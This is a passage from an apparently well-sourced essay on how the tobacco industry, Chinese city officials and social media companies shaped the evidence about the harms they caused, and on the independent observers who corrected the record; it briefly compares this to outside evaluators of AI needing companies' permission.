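In December 1953 the heads of nearly all the large American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. They had not met as a group since 1939, when a court convicted their companies of fixing prices. Executives from Hill & Knowlton, a public relations firm, also attended. According to PBS's *A Council of War*, the firm's notes record that the companies wanted a campaign "entirely 'pro cigarette' in nature". They had in mind a committee for public information.

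John Hill, the firm's president, thought that if the companies just called the case against cigarettes unproven, people would assume they were protecting their sales. He advised them to sponsor research, and they set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee. Some researchers had suggested giving the money to the American Cancer Society or the National Cancer Institute, arguing that the public would believe only an independent body, but the companies kept control of the programme. Brandt was a witness for one side in a lawsuit, but his account of these weeks rests largely on Hill & Knowlton's files. Hill gave them to the Wisconsin Historical Society in 1964, and historians could first use the tobacco files in 1992.

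The companies announced the committee on 4 January 1954 in "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", a full-page advertisement in 448 newspapers that reached an estimated 43 million people. The text survives in *TIRC Announced*, a document from the industry's released files. The companies said they believed their products were "not injurious to health", but they attributed most of the scientific argument to "distinguished authorities", who they said saw no proof that smoking was one of the causes of lung cancer and no agreement about what the cause was. They called people's health a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business" and promised to put a scientist of "unimpeachable integrity" in charge of the research.

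That scientist was Clarence Cook Little, who had a good reputation in cancer research. The people around him were less independent. The committee's first chairman had just retired as head of the tobacco company Brown & Williamson, and its executive director came from Hill & Knowlton and had no scientific training. Industry lawyers oversaw the committee's work. Its offices were in the Empire State Building, one floor below Hill & Knowlton's, according to TobaccoTactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*. The companies chose a board of scientists to advise on grants, and none of its original members had publicly endorsed the link between smoking and cancer.

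### Why research worked better than denial

The committee mostly paid for basic research on how cancers develop. Little testified in a 1960 court case that it had funded no studies of tobacco smoke because nobody had proved that smoke caused cancer. It had also funded no epidemiology, the study of disease in whole populations, although the case against smoking rested mainly on epidemiology. In a 1989 survey of scientists with grants from the committee's successor, only one in six said their work had anything to do with smoking and health. Most of them believed that smoking caused serious disease, so the industry could benefit from their work without changing their minds.

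A call for more research remains plausible even as each new study makes a flat denial harder to believe, because scientists always have more to learn and usually say so. In 1957 a group of experts from American health bodies declared it "beyond reasonable doubt" that smoking was a cause of lung cancer, and added that further research was needed to clarify many details. The tobacco companies could agree that more research was needed, ignore the finding about cancer, and go on selling while the question stayed open, as Kehoe's rule had allowed for leaded petrol.

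Paying for research also gave the companies real findings to talk about. Bero's *Tobacco industry manipulation of research* describes how law firms working for them funded studies of genetic factors in lung disease and of the effects of stress and diet. Such work could be sound, and smoking is not the only cause of lung disease. Bero reports that industry-funded studies tend to reach results that suit the funder, yet their methods are not consistently worse than those of other studies. The bias can come from the way researchers carry out the study, but also from the choice of question or the decision whether to publish, which a journal that checks a paper's methods will usually miss.

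The industry also publicised critics who had come to their doubts independently. Ronald Fisher, one of the most important statisticians of the twentieth century, pointed out that nobody had run a randomised experiment on smoking, and suggested that an inherited trait might make people both smoke and get cancer. Joseph Berkson, a physician and statistician at the Mayo Clinic, thought the studies might have selected their subjects badly, and he distrusted results that blamed one habit for so many diseases. Their questions were reasonable, though both men later became paid consultants to the industry.

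In 1959 Jerome Cornfield of the National Cancer Institute and five colleagues answered them. If smokers get lung cancer nine times as often as non-smokers, and a gene explains the whole difference, the gene must be at least nine times as common among smokers. If a tenth of non-smokers carry it, at least nine-tenths of smokers must too, and nobody had found such a gene. Doll and Bradford Hill added that an inherited trait could not explain why lung cancer had become so much more common within fifty years. Cornfield and his colleagues replied to Berkson that the London fog of 1952 had also raised deaths from several diseases, and that nobody doubted the fog was to blame.

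The exchange did little to settle the question for the public. Cornfield's answer to Fisher's one-sentence objection takes a paragraph, and the companies kept repeating the objection after specialists had dealt with it.

### Advertising and press coverage

The companies influenced the press in two ways. They supplied quotations, and they bought advertising.

From 1954, magazine articles on smoking and disease usually came with a highlighted reply from the Research Committee, often signed by Little. When the American Cancer Society presented a large new study in June 1954, for example, *U.S. News & World Report* put it on the cover and printed a comment by Little alongside, as the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Covering Cancer?* recounts. Brandt says the committee typically told reporters that the latest study had found nothing new and was "merely" statistical. Editors could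 run such a reply out of fairness, without pressure from advertisers.

The effect of advertising is harder to measure, because nobody can see the articles that editors decided not to run. In *Cigarette advertising and magazine coverage of the hazards of smoking*, Warner, Goldenhar and McLaughlin (1992) recorded whether each of 99 American magazines had published an article on the risks of smoking in a given year, covering 25 years between 1959 and 1986. They compared magazines that carried cigarette advertisements with those that did not, adjusting for other factors that might affect coverage.

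| Magazines | Yearly chance of an article, no cigarette advertising | Yearly chance, with cigarette advertising | Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 99 | 11.9% | 8.3% | 0.73 (0.42 to 1.30) |
| Women's magazines | 11.7% | 5.0% | 0.13 (0.02 to 0.69) |

The odds ratio compares the odds of an article in magazines that took the advertising with the odds in magazines that did not, and a ratio of 1 means no difference. The confidence interval for all magazines together includes 1, so the gap could be due to chance. The interval for women's magazines does not include 1, but it is so wide that the true effect might be modest or very large.

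Warner and colleagues got a clearer result for magazines as a whole when they looked at the share of each magazine's advertising income that came from cigarettes. A magazine with the average share, 6 per cent, was 38 per cent less likely to cover the risks of smoking in a given year than one with no cigarette advertising (confidence interval 18 to 55 per cent).

This does not prove that advertisers caused the lack of coverage, since an editor who cares about health may both refuse cigarette advertisements and commission articles on cancer. Even the magazines without such advertising ran an article on smoking only about once every eight years, so advertising can explain only part of the neglect.

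Elizabeth Whelan, a public health specialist who wrote for women's magazines in the 1970s, told a US Senate committee that editors regularly cut her criticisms of smoking (Whelan, 2002, *Tobacco's Deadly Secret*). One magazine asked her for an article on how to protect your man from cancer. When she wrote about smoking, the editors paid her in full but returned the article, explaining that they had too many advertisements that month to fit it in.

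Coverage of passive smoking shows the effect of quotations more clearly. By 1986 the US Surgeon General and the National Academy of Sciences had both concluded that passive smoking caused disease. Two coders read 272 articles about the research, published between 1981 and 1994 in five large American newspapers and a range of magazines. They judged that 62 per cent left the reader thinking the research was still controversial, and this share did not fall as the evidence grew. More than half of the newspaper articles quoted someone from the tobacco industry, but only 15 of the 121 studies that the articles cited came from industry-sponsored projects or publications. The impression of controversy in newspapers therefore came much more from industry spokesmen than from industry-sponsored research.

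Magazines that accepted tobacco advertising were more likely to present the research on passive smoking as controversial. The coders found no such pattern among the newspapers, whose habit of quoting both sides is a likelier reason that they presented it that way. But the industry's success was limited, as the coders judged that 94 per cent of the newspaper articles and 79 per cent of the magazine articles left the reader thinking that passive smoking was a health hazard.

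### The records the industry did not hold

The companies had little influence over how scientists gathered the evidence, though they could influence how people interpreted it. The case-control studies of 1950 relied on hospital patients, and the later, stronger studies relied on data about deaths. By the early twentieth century, doctors in most rich countries certified the cause of each death for the public register, according to *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation*. These routine records first revealed the rise in lung cancer. According to *Medicine and the Public*, the rise worried British health officials enough that the Medical Research Council held a conference on it in February 1947, and the work of Doll and Bradford Hill followed.

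In the early 1950s Doll and Bradford Hill asked British doctors about their smoking, and about 40,000 replied. The two researchers then recorded which of them died and from what cause. This design, called a cohort study, removes the main weakness of the earlier studies, because people describe their habits before they fall ill. Heavy smokers died of lung cancer at 24 times the rate of non-smokers. In the United States, Cuyler Hammond and Daniel Horn did similar work for the American Cancer Society, a charity. Its 22,000 volunteers followed 187,766 men, and regular cigarette smokers had a death rate 63 per cent higher than men who had never smoked.

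A death certificate counts as a physical trace here because it records a death that happened regardless of what anyone says about smoking. The companies could suggest other explanations for the pattern, but they could not alter the certificates. Researchers also had a good comparison group, because 32,381 of the men in the American study had never smoked. If nearly everyone had smoked, researchers would have found its effects much harder to detect.

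The industry's control of the press was also incomplete. In 1982 Whelan's organisation, the American Council on Science and Health, reviewed how eighteen magazines had covered smoking since 1965. Only five refused cigarette advertising as a matter of policy, and these five had the best coverage. *Reader's Digest* campaigned hardest against smoking. Consumers Union, which tested products for its members, ran its own laboratory tests of 27 cigarette brands in 1953 and warned that smokers could not rely on cigarette advertising for information about tar and nicotine.

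### Official reports and the rate of quitting

Between 1957 and 1960, the Medical Research Council, the US Surgeon General and the World Health Organization all concluded that smoking was a cause of lung cancer. American doctors were slower to agree publicly. In 1961 the *New England Journal of Medicine* printed articles by Wynder and Little and advised readers to make up their own minds, although Garland had called the evidence proof eight years earlier. In 1962 the Royal College of Physicians, a professional body of British doctors, published a report that attributed many early deaths to smoking. It helped bring about an official inquiry in the United States, which produced the Surgeon General's report of 1964.

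Researchers used government surveys of about 140,000 current and former smokers to estimate what share of smokers had quit each year since 1950, and compared it with the number of articles on smoking and health in American magazines. Among smokers aged 35 to 50, the quitting rate and the number of articles rose and fell together for much of the next thirty years. In most years before 1955, fewer than 0.5 per cent quit. In 1964, magazines ran 75 articles, the most in any year of the period, and over 2.5 per cent quit. Both numbers then dropped for two years.

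This pattern did not hold in two periods. Magazines covered the expert report of 1957 widely, often with the Research Committee's reply beside it, but quitting hardly changed. Coverage was heavy again from 1978 to 1980, much of it about a government scientist's suggestion that companies could make a safe cigarette, and quitting fell. Smokers seem to have responded much less to news that experts were arguing than to news that they agreed, so Hill's strategy of publicizing the arguments was probably well chosen.

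The evidence is limited because people had to remember when they quit, sometimes decades later, and because years with many articles often had other news and new measures too. In 1967, for example, regulators required broadcasters who ran cigarette commercials to give free airtime to messages against smoking, and quitting rose over the next two years. The industry later accepted a ban on broadcast advertising from January 1971, which also ended the free messages. In 1971 and 1972, the quitting rate in this age group fell below 1 per cent.

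Quitting among smokers aged 20 to 34 also followed the coverage, though less closely. But coverage had no visible effect on how many teenagers and young adults took up smoking. Among men aged 18 to 21, about 12 to 14 per cent started smoking each year in the 1950s. This rate began to fall only around the time of the television messages, and was about 5 per cent by 1982–83.

### The tobacco documents

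The industry kept its public position until the end of the century. In 1998 the chairman of Philip Morris said that he did not know whether anyone had died from smoking. By then the public could compare such statements with what company scientists had written in private. For instance, Alan Rodgman of R. J. Reynolds reported in 1959 that his laboratory had identified about thirty compounds from one chemical family in cigarette smoke, eight of which caused cancer in mice.

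The companies had tried to keep such papers secret. American courts can make the parties to a lawsuit hand over relevant documents, but communications with lawyers are often exempt. According to Bero, company lawyers therefore helped to choose, fund and supervise research. In 1986 Brown & Williamson's lawyer advised that the firm's parent company should stop producing information abroad that could help people suing the industry.

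Three kinds of forced disclosure defeated this. In the mid-1990s whistleblowers passed internal papers to outsiders. In 1995 Congressman Henry Waxman put others into the Congressional Record, including a 1970 report on research with smokers, printed under the heading *Tobacco and America's Youth*. In 1998 the companies settled a lawsuit by Minnesota and a health insurer, and later that year a larger one with 46 states. These settlements made millions of documents public.

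The documents can't explain the whole correction, because the public had accepted the harm, and many people had stopped smoking, well before the documents became public. In January 1954, 41 per cent of Americans told Gallup that smoking was one of the causes of lung cancer. By the early 1980s, over 90 per cent of people in surveys thought it caused the disease. Cigarette sales per person in the United States began their long decline in 1974.

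The documents mattered more for the later measures. The 1998 settlement required the industry to dissolve the Research Committee's successor and two related bodies, and in 2006 a federal judge barred US companies from recreating them (Matthes, Fabbri and colleagues, 2023, *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?*). The revelations also helped start negotiations for a World Health Organization treaty on tobacco. One of its articles requires governments to protect their health policies from the industry (Gilmore, Barry and Fabbri, 2025, *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*).

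Even so, the industry continues to publish research. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* (Braun, Klingelhöfer and colleagues, 2024) counted 158 scientific articles in 2009 with at least one author from a tobacco company or its research institutes, and 575 in 2021. Much of this is chemistry and agricultural research, and China's state-owned tobacco company is the largest contributor. But Gilmore and colleagues argue that company research also dominates the literature on some newer nicotine products, whose safety is still uncertain.

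### Did the correction need independent observers?

On one reading, the tobacco case refutes the argument, because it shows that partial control of the evidence is not enough to stop a society from correcting a harm. The industry paid scientists, chose their questions, placed its replies beside the news and spent heavily on advertising in the magazines that might have exposed it. The public still learned the truth, and the share of American adults who smoked fell from about 42 per cent in 1965 to about 12 per cent in 2022.

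On the other reading, the correction succeeded because the industry had only partial control. The Medical Research Council, the American Cancer Society, the death registers and *Reader's Digest* did not depend on its money or permission. This fits the weaker premise, which the case of lead did not refute, that some observers must be independent enough to get a clean measurement and publish it. Tobacco also had many more such observers than lead. If Doll and Bradford Hill had lost their funding, Hammond and Horn would have reached much the same result, whereas lead research had depended heavily on Patterson.

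The second reading can be made to fit almost any past case, because there is nearly always some independent observer to credit with the correction. A better test is whether correction went faster where observers were more independent. The evidence from tobacco suggests it did. Women's magazines that carried cigarette advertising covered the risks less often than those that did not. Smokers did not respond to the expert report of 1957, when the industry's reply often ran beside the news, but many quit in 1964, when the medical profession took a united position.

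Philip Morris used political and administrative tactics to delay the US government's assessment of passive smoking by two and a half years, until December 1992, according to Landman and Glantz (2009).

Independent observers were enough to make the harm of smoking known in Britain, but they could not make the government act on it. British scientists did some of the best early work, and the country's doctors reported in 1962. But for about thirty years, British governments preferred voluntary agreements with the tobacco companies, and they took advice from a committee that included scientists nominated by the industry. The first agreement, in 1972, provided for "health hints" on packets, such as the suggestion to leave a long stub. Health warnings became compulsory in 1991, after a European directive that the British government had opposed, and they covered 6 per cent of the packet.

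Many people died because of the delay, though nobody can say how many of those deaths the industry's strategy caused. An estimated 320,000 Americans died from smoking in 1982, nearly thirty years after the Plaza Hotel meeting, and tobacco now kills over 8 million people a year worldwide, according to Gannon, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Big tobacco's dirty tricks*. Some of these deaths would have happened even with perfect information, because nicotine is addictive and cancers take decades to develop. In 1953, Garland thought governments would have acted quickly on the same evidence against a food contaminant that was not habit-forming and had no rich industry advertising it. Cigarettes were both addictive and advertised by a rich industry, so nobody can tell from the record how much of the delay came from addiction and how much from advertising.

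The companies influenced the press as advertisers. An editor could refuse their advertisements, as *Reader's Digest* did, and lose some income but still have reporters, printing presses and readers. The companies did not write the news or decide who saw which articles, and researchers did not need tobacco products to count the deaths from smoking. Tobacco is therefore strong evidence that a society can correct a harm when the industry responsible pays some of the people who study and report on it. It is much weaker evidence about a technology that those people need to do their work.

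## Air pollution in Chinese cities: a foreign monitor under censorship

*Particulate matter air pollution*, a 2025 medical review, reports that the average concentration of fine particles in Chinese cities fell by a third between 2013 and 2017, and cites an estimate of 47,000 fewer deaths in the cities studied. If a society needs independent observers to correct a diffuse harm, China had little chance of such an improvement. Chinese editors in 2008 could not refuse their government's orders the way American editors could refuse tobacco companies' money, and the same government ran the instruments that measured air pollution and owned many of the power stations and steelworks that caused it.

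Fine particles, or PM2.5, are soot, dust and chemical droplets no more than 2.5 thousandths of a millimetre across, about a thirtieth as wide as a human hair. Most come from burning coal, oil and wood, and some form in the air from exhaust gases. The nose and throat catch coarser dust, but fine particles reach the deepest parts of the lungs. Over years they cause heart disease and weaken the lungs, but doctors can't tell which heart attacks they caused. People can see thick smog, but they can't judge the concentration of particles by eye, and on a damp day they may mistake smog for fog.

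City officials had good reason to report low pollution figures. Since 2005 the central government has judged city leaders partly on environmental targets, as Fisman, Wang and Ye explain in *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (2026). It also judges them on economic growth, and closing a steelworks reduces pollution but hurts growth. Lowering the reading takes little effort and doesn't slow growth, and the cities' own environmental bureaus ran the monitors. The official index also gave no separate figure for PM2.5, counting it only as part of PM10, which includes particles up to four times as wide.

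### The monitor on the embassy roof

In 2008 the US embassy in Beijing, worried about the health of its staff and their families, installed a monitor on its roof and began posting PM2.5 readings on Twitter every hour. American consulates in Shanghai, Guangzhou, Chengdu and Shenyang set up their own between 2011 and 2013. China blocked Twitter in 2009, but phone apps and Chinese microblogs copied the figures, so residents could compare them with the official reports. One evening in November 2010 the reading exceeded the top of the scale, and the embassy's automatic message described the air as "crazy bad", a phrase a staff member had written as a joke. Newspapers around the world reported it.

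In 2009, according to a leaked American diplomatic cable, China's Foreign Ministry complained that the American embassy's readings confused the public by contradicting the city's own, and asked the embassy to show them only to Americans. In June 2012 Wu Xiaoqing, a deputy environment minister, said publicly that foreign missions were breaking the Vienna Convention, the treaty on diplomatic relations, by publishing such data. He added that one monitor could not represent a whole city. The embassy kept publishing. The same treaty bars the host country's police from entering an embassy without permission, so they could not remove the monitor.

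Wu's second point was reasonable, since the embassy was measuring the air above a single rooftop in one district. But *Association Between PM2.5 and Daily Hospital Admissions for Heart Failure*, a study of Beijing hospitals, cites earlier research that found the embassy's readings roughly comparable with levels across the city. The study used the embassy's figures because nobody else had published daily PM2.5 readings for the period it covered.

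### The government's own network

By the time Wu complained, the government had begun to publish its own figures. Beijing released its first hourly PM2.5 readings in January 2012, after months of demands on Chinese microblogs. The next month, the central government added PM2.5 to the national air quality standard. A first group of 74 cities started publishing readings in January 2013.

In the same month, still air trapped pollution over north-eastern China for about two weeks. Readings from the embassy's monitor reached 886 micrograms per cubic metre, against a World Health Organization guideline of 25 for a daily average. The Chinese press covered the episode widely, and expatriates called it the "airpocalypse". According to *Air Pollution in Major Chinese Cities*, the government's efforts against pollution increased markedly afterwards. In September 2013 the State Council, China's cabinet,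 issued a plan to cut pollution from coal, steel and cement, and in March 2014 Premier Li Keqiang told the national legislature that China would declare war on pollution. The new monitoring network grew to 1,497 automatic stations in 367 cities. *China's War on Pollution*, by Greenstone, He and colleagues, reports that the network covered 98 per cent of the population and that cutting pollution became one of the main targets by which the government judged and promoted officials.

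Even so, the government kept censoring the foreign figures. In 2014 the authorities banned a popular app from sharing the embassy's data before a summit that President Obama attended, according to New India Abroad's *US embassies end pollution data popular in China and India*.

### What changed when machines took the readings

Automation made it possible to estimate how inaccurate the earlier official readings had been. Cities switched to automatic monitoring on different days, and *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compared the figures from just before and just after each switch, making 654 comparisons. Changing the equipment would not make the air suddenly dirtier, so a jump on that day must come from the measuring or the reporting. Reported PM10 jumped by 35 per cent and stayed up. Fraud need not explain the whole gap, because some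 of the older methods may have been poor, and Greenstone and colleagues call the earlier information "biased and imperfect".

The low figures had affected what people did. After automation, residents searched online more often for face masks and air filters, and such searches predict purchases well. *From Fog to Smog* (Barwick, Li and colleagues, 2024) examined the wider effects of the monitoring programme. Because the programme reached cities in stages, the study could compare cities that already had public readings with cities still waiting for them. Once people had the readings, they stayed indoors more on bad days and spent more on protective products. These habits made polluted air less deadly. By a conservative estimate, the health benefits were worth about ten times what the programme cost.

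These benefits did not require the government to close any factories. In the lead case, by contrast, people could do little with accurate information, because they could not avoid breathing the exhaust from other people's cars. Chinese residents still had to pay for filters and masks, though, and a street vendor can't stay indoors whenever the reading is high.

### How cities influenced the new monitors

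Automatic monitors still need maintenance. City bureaus did this at first, which gave them a chance to tamper with the readings. A common trick was to spray water near the sensors, which lowered the PM2.5 readings. In Xi'an, officials stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers. When the readings became suspiciously low, they sometimes took the stuffing out and put it back once pollution rose.

In 2016 the central government handed the monitoring stations to six private companies. The environment ministry paid the companies directly so that they would not need the cities' money. It gave each company stations scattered over several distant provinces, and none in its home city.

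But the same six companies also sell local environmental bureaus other equipment and services, such as extra monitors for industrial zones. Fisman and colleagues collected 431 of these contracts from 2015 to 2018 and compared each city's purchases from the company that ran its national monitors with its purchases from the other five. Before the handover, the average chance that a city bought something from any one of the companies in a given quarter was 12.5 per cent. After it, the chance for the company running the city's monitors rose by 16.6 percentage points relative to the others. The increase came only from cities whose leaders were 57 or younger, and so still eligible for promotion at the next National People's Congress.

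Around the time a city signed one of these contracts, its monitors reported less pollution, but satellite estimates over the same stations did not change. Local officials also penalised fewer firms within 15 kilometres of a station for air pollution. Fisman and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that this collusion cancelled 65 to 130 per cent of any improvement from the handover in these cities.

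The satellite estimates are much less precise than ground monitors, so they could miss a small improvement in the air. Such a miss would not explain why the contracts went to the companies running the monitors, or why only leaders hoping for promotion signed more of them. Some of the improvement in China's official figures after 2016 is therefore probably false, although the satellites do show a real drop at the end of 2015.

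Fisman and colleagues also avoided a more detailed set of satellite data because its makers had used machine learning to combine satellite observations with the official ground readings. If officials had falsified those readings, the error would have carried over into the data meant to check them. The contracts came from a government database that in 2024 stopped showing the public records more than three years old. The researchers had downloaded the contracts before the change, but someone starting the same study now could not get them there.

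### Would China have acted anyway?

The government knew about smog without the American monitor, because its leaders lived in Beijing and breathed the air there. Before and during the 2008 Olympic Games, when few people had heard of the embassy's readings, it had cut PM2.5 in and around the city by an average of 31 per cent. It also wanted accurate figures because it could not discipline city leaders on the basis of numbers they had falsified. The central government introduced both the automatic stations and the private operators to try to stop local officials from deceiving it.

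These reasons explain the campaign against pollution better than they explain the decision to publish the readings. A government that only wanted to control its cities could have collected accurate figures and kept them secret. The decision to publish PM2.5 readings also came a year before the smog of January 2013, after a public argument about the gap between the embassy's figures and the city's. The embassy's monitor probably brought public readings forward, perhaps by several years, and played a smaller part in the decision to cut pollution.

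A study of other cities suggests that an embassy monitor can also lead to cleaner air. *US Embassy Air Quality Tweets Led to Global Health Benefits* (Jha and La Nauze, 2022) examined about 40 cities where American missions published readings and found that this reduced PM2.5. The University of Queensland's *Real time air quality data life saving* (2022) reports the study's estimate of the health benefit for the median city as 171 million Australian dollars a year. One doubt is that the State Department may have chosen to install monitors where concern about pollution was already growing. It is also unclear how the readings reduced pollution. In an article by the journalist Chana Schoenberger, Burke, an outside economist, presumes that greater awareness led local officials to act.

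Residents could see the smog, which helped them believe the monitor, although it is also a reason to think the monitor mattered less. They might easily have suspected the United States, a rival power, of exaggerating, but they could check an alarming reading by looking out of the window. The official figures often didn't match what they saw. Nobody could check Patterson's measurements of lead by eye. The embassy also published readings every hour, on clean days as well as dirty ones, so it was hard to accuse it of picking the worst moments.

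### The State Department stops publishing

The embassy was independent of the Chinese government because it answered to the American government. On 4 March 2025 the State Department told its embassies and consulates worldwide to stop publishing air quality readings, according to CBS News' *State Department suspends reporting air quality levels staff and families relied on*. The department said it could no longer afford to publish them. The monitors were already in place, and Eos' *Air Quality Data from U.S. Embassies Removed* (2025) reported that some experts believed they were still collecting data. The economist in Schoenberger's article had also pointed to Jha and La Nauze's finding that cleaner air reduced the hardship pay the department owed its diplomats by enough to cover the cost of the monitors.

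In January 2025 the network had 70 working monitors in 50 countries. When the data stopped, six of those countries lost their only air quality monitoring, and another 28 lost their only monitors that met regulatory standards, according to CREA's *U.S. embassy AQ data halt*. Scientists in Thailand had also used the Bangkok embassy's monitor to calibrate low-cost sensors across the region, the journalist Rebecca Root reports. Without a reference instrument, the readings from those sensors can all drift unnoticed.

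The State Department said past readings would stay on a US Environmental Protection Agency website. But Achanta and Aung (2025), in *Air quality indicators*, describe losing a publication because of the shutdown. The *Bulletin of the World Health Organization* had accepted their paper, which used the embassy data to study the health effects of cleaner air in five Indian cities during the pandemic. The journal withdrew the acceptance because the raw data were no longer public.

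China can manage without the embassy's readings far better than it could have in 2010, because it now has a national network that satellites can partially check. The embassy helped end the government's monopoly on the figures because its monitor sampled the same air that everyone in Beijing breathed, and it didn't need permission from the people responsible for that air. Outside evaluators of AI systems often do need permission from the companies they evaluate. But five American monitors could not ensure that official readings were honest in 367 cities. Detecting which cities had influenced their monitors required satellite data, contract records and researchers who were free to compare them. Reducing the pollution also required a central government that wanted to reduce it.

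## Social media: a medium accused of harming its users

Researchers who want to know what Instagram shows teenagers usually have to ask Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook. They can't set up their own monitor, as the American embassy in Beijing did to measure air pollution. Meta's software also determines how many of its users see a post accusing Meta of harming them. No maker of petrol or cigarettes was in that position, which makes social media the nearest precedent for AI.

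The main accusation is that platforms such as Instagram, TikTok and YouTube make teenagers anxious and depressed. In a regular survey by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 36 per cent of high-school girls reported persistent sadness or hopelessness in 2011, and 57 per cent did in 2021. Teenagers took up smartphones and social media over the same years, but the two trends could coincide for other reasons, and no doctor can tell which girls would have been well without Instagram. Scientists eventually agreed that lead and smoking were harmful, but they still disagree about social media, so nobody can yet say whether recent measures by governments and courts are correcting a real harm or are mistaken.

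### What the platforms control

A platform has far more posts to show each user than that user will ever read. Its software predicts how likely the user is to watch, like or comment on each one, and shows the highest-scoring posts first. The company chooses which reactions count and can change its choice overnight. Users see only their own feeds, so an outsider can't easily find out what a million other people saw.

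Ranking gives a company some power over its own reputation. In September 2021 the *New York Times* reported that Facebook, as Meta was then called, had tested putting favourable stories about itself into users' feeds in three American cities. A spokesman replied that the stories were labelled as coming from Facebook. In April 2024 Facebook blocked links to the *Kansas Reflector*, a small news site that had just published a column criticising Facebook. Meta apologised and blamed an error in its security systems. That explanation may well be true, but outsiders could not check it.

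The companies also hold the best data on users' behaviour, including what each person saw and for how long. Only they can run an experiment across a whole platform. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) points out that scientists depend on the companies even for basic information about how the platforms work.

Scientists can still ask teenagers how much time they spend online, much as Doll and Bradford Hill asked doctors about cigarettes. But people remember a daily packet of cigarettes better than a hundred glances at a phone. In 2021, Douglas Parry and colleagues pooled studies that compared people's estimates of their digital media use with automatic logs, and found a correlation of only about 0.38, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Users can give researchers the logs from their phones, but these show how long someone spent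 on Instagram, not what Instagram showed them.

### The 2020 election studies

The most ambitious attempt to get around this problem was a set of experiments that Meta ran with outside academics during the 2020 US presidential election. Meta did not pay the academics, who registered their plans in advance and had final control over the text of the main papers. But only Meta's staff could handle the raw data.

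The first four papers appeared in *Science* and *Nature* in July 2023. For one of them, Andrew Guess and colleagues gave more than 20,000 consenting users on each of Facebook and Instagram a feed sorted by time instead of predicted interest. Over the three months of the experiment, these users spent less time on the platforms and saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes hardly changed. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote that the studies added to the evidence that its platforms were not a major cause of political hostility.

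Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, had watched the project as an independent observer. He judged the research rigorous and trustworthy, but he called the arrangement "independence by permission" and advised against using it as a model. Meta's staff knew what data existed and how the systems worked, while the academics could ask only about things they knew of. Meta had also influenced which studies got done.

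In September 2024 Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues reported the kind of problem one would expect from Wagner's description. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* showed that Meta had made emergency changes to Facebook's ranking around the election to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. The control group in Guess's experiment used the ordinary feed, so these changes reduced the misinformation it saw. The experiment had therefore compared a chronological feed with an unusually cautious version of Facebook's ranking. Its results hold for those months, but they don't support the conclusion many readers might have drawn, that Facebook's ranking normally protects people from untrustworthy sources.

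Meta had spoken publicly about emergency measures in 2020, and it need not have meant to spoil the experiment, since it had its own reasons to change the system that the scientists were measuring. General Motors, by contrast, could not have altered the lead in Greenland's ice while Patterson was studying it.

### CrowdTangle and the European rule

For several years outsiders had a tool that needed much less cooperation. CrowdTangle, which Facebook bought in 2016, let researchers and journalists see which public posts were getting the most reactions. Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* reporter, used it to publish daily lists of the ten best-performing American posts with links, and right-wing commentators often dominated them. Facebook objected, correctly, that a count of reactions does not show how many people saw a post, but the public had no access to the company's figures for views.

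Meta closed CrowdTangle on 14 August 2024, less than three months before the US presidential election. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, includes some data that CrowdTangle lacked, such as view counts. Researchers at universities and non-profits can apply to use it, but most newsrooms that had used CrowdTangle to monitor Meta's platforms lost their access.

The European Union has tried to give researchers a legal right to platforms' data. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to open their public data to qualified researchers. Researchers can also apply to a national regulator for data that the companies keep private. They must show that they are independent of commercial interests and explain how the data would help them study a serious risk to Europeans, such as one to minors or to mental health. If the regulator approves, it orders the platform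 to supply the data. The platform can object on grounds such as security or trade secrets, and the regulator rules on the objection.

The detailed rules for private data took effect only on 29 October 2025, so as of 2026 no study that follows teenagers for several years could have used the system from start to finish. Compliance with the older duty to share public data has also been poor. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok were breaching it, and in December it fined X 120 million euros, partly for obstructing researchers. Scientists still need permission to use private data under Article 40, but it comes from a regulator with no commercial interest in the platform.

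### Who pays the scientists and checks their papers

Scientists also have financial and personal ties to the platforms. Bak-Coleman and colleagues examined 295 articles about social media in *Science*, *Nature*, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* and related journals. They searched public records for authors who had worked for, received money from or collaborated with Meta, Google, Microsoft or X within the period covered by each journal's disclosure rules (three to five years). They found that 49 per cent of the articles had at least one author with such a tie, but only 20 per cent of all 295 disclosed one anywhere in the text. Of the 227 articles that explicitly declared no competing interests, 42 per cent had an author with such a tie.

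Editors and reviewers had ties to industry too. About a third of the papers with an academic editor were handled by someone with a recent connection to one of the companies, and none of the published articles mentioned it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues also looked at 82 reviewers who had let journals print their names, and found that about 30 per cent had ties. If anonymous reviewers have ties at a similar rate, roughly four in five of the articles had a link to industry through the research, editing or review. That estimate is less certain than the count of authors with ties, because reviewers who agree to be named may differ from the rest.

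A tie to a company does not show that a researcher is biased. The most common tie was past collaboration with a company's employees. A paper counted as having a tie even if only one of its many authors had one, and a Google grant counted even if the paper was about Facebook. Only 21 per cent of the 1,210 authors had any tie. But public records miss many ties. When Bak-Coleman and colleagues checked the editors' CVs, they found that public sources revealed only 14 per cent of the years in which a company had funded the editors.

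The choice of topics is more worrying than the totals. Industry ties were unusually common in research on why people share false news and unusually rare in research on how platforms shape what spreads. Companies would benefit if research focused more on users' mistakes than on platform design. But the pattern could also arise without any steering, since companies may just support scientists who are already more interested in users. Roughly half of the research on mental health, about the average share, had industry ties, and public records show none for the rest.

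### What the companies had found themselves

Much of the public case against Meta came from inside the company. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager, copied thousands of pages of internal documents and gave them to US authorities and the *Wall Street Journal*. One slide from 2019 read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." The figure referred to girls who already had such worries. Facebook replied that on 11 of the 12 problems in the research, including loneliness and anxiety but not body image, more of the girls who struggled with them said Instagram helped than said it hurt.

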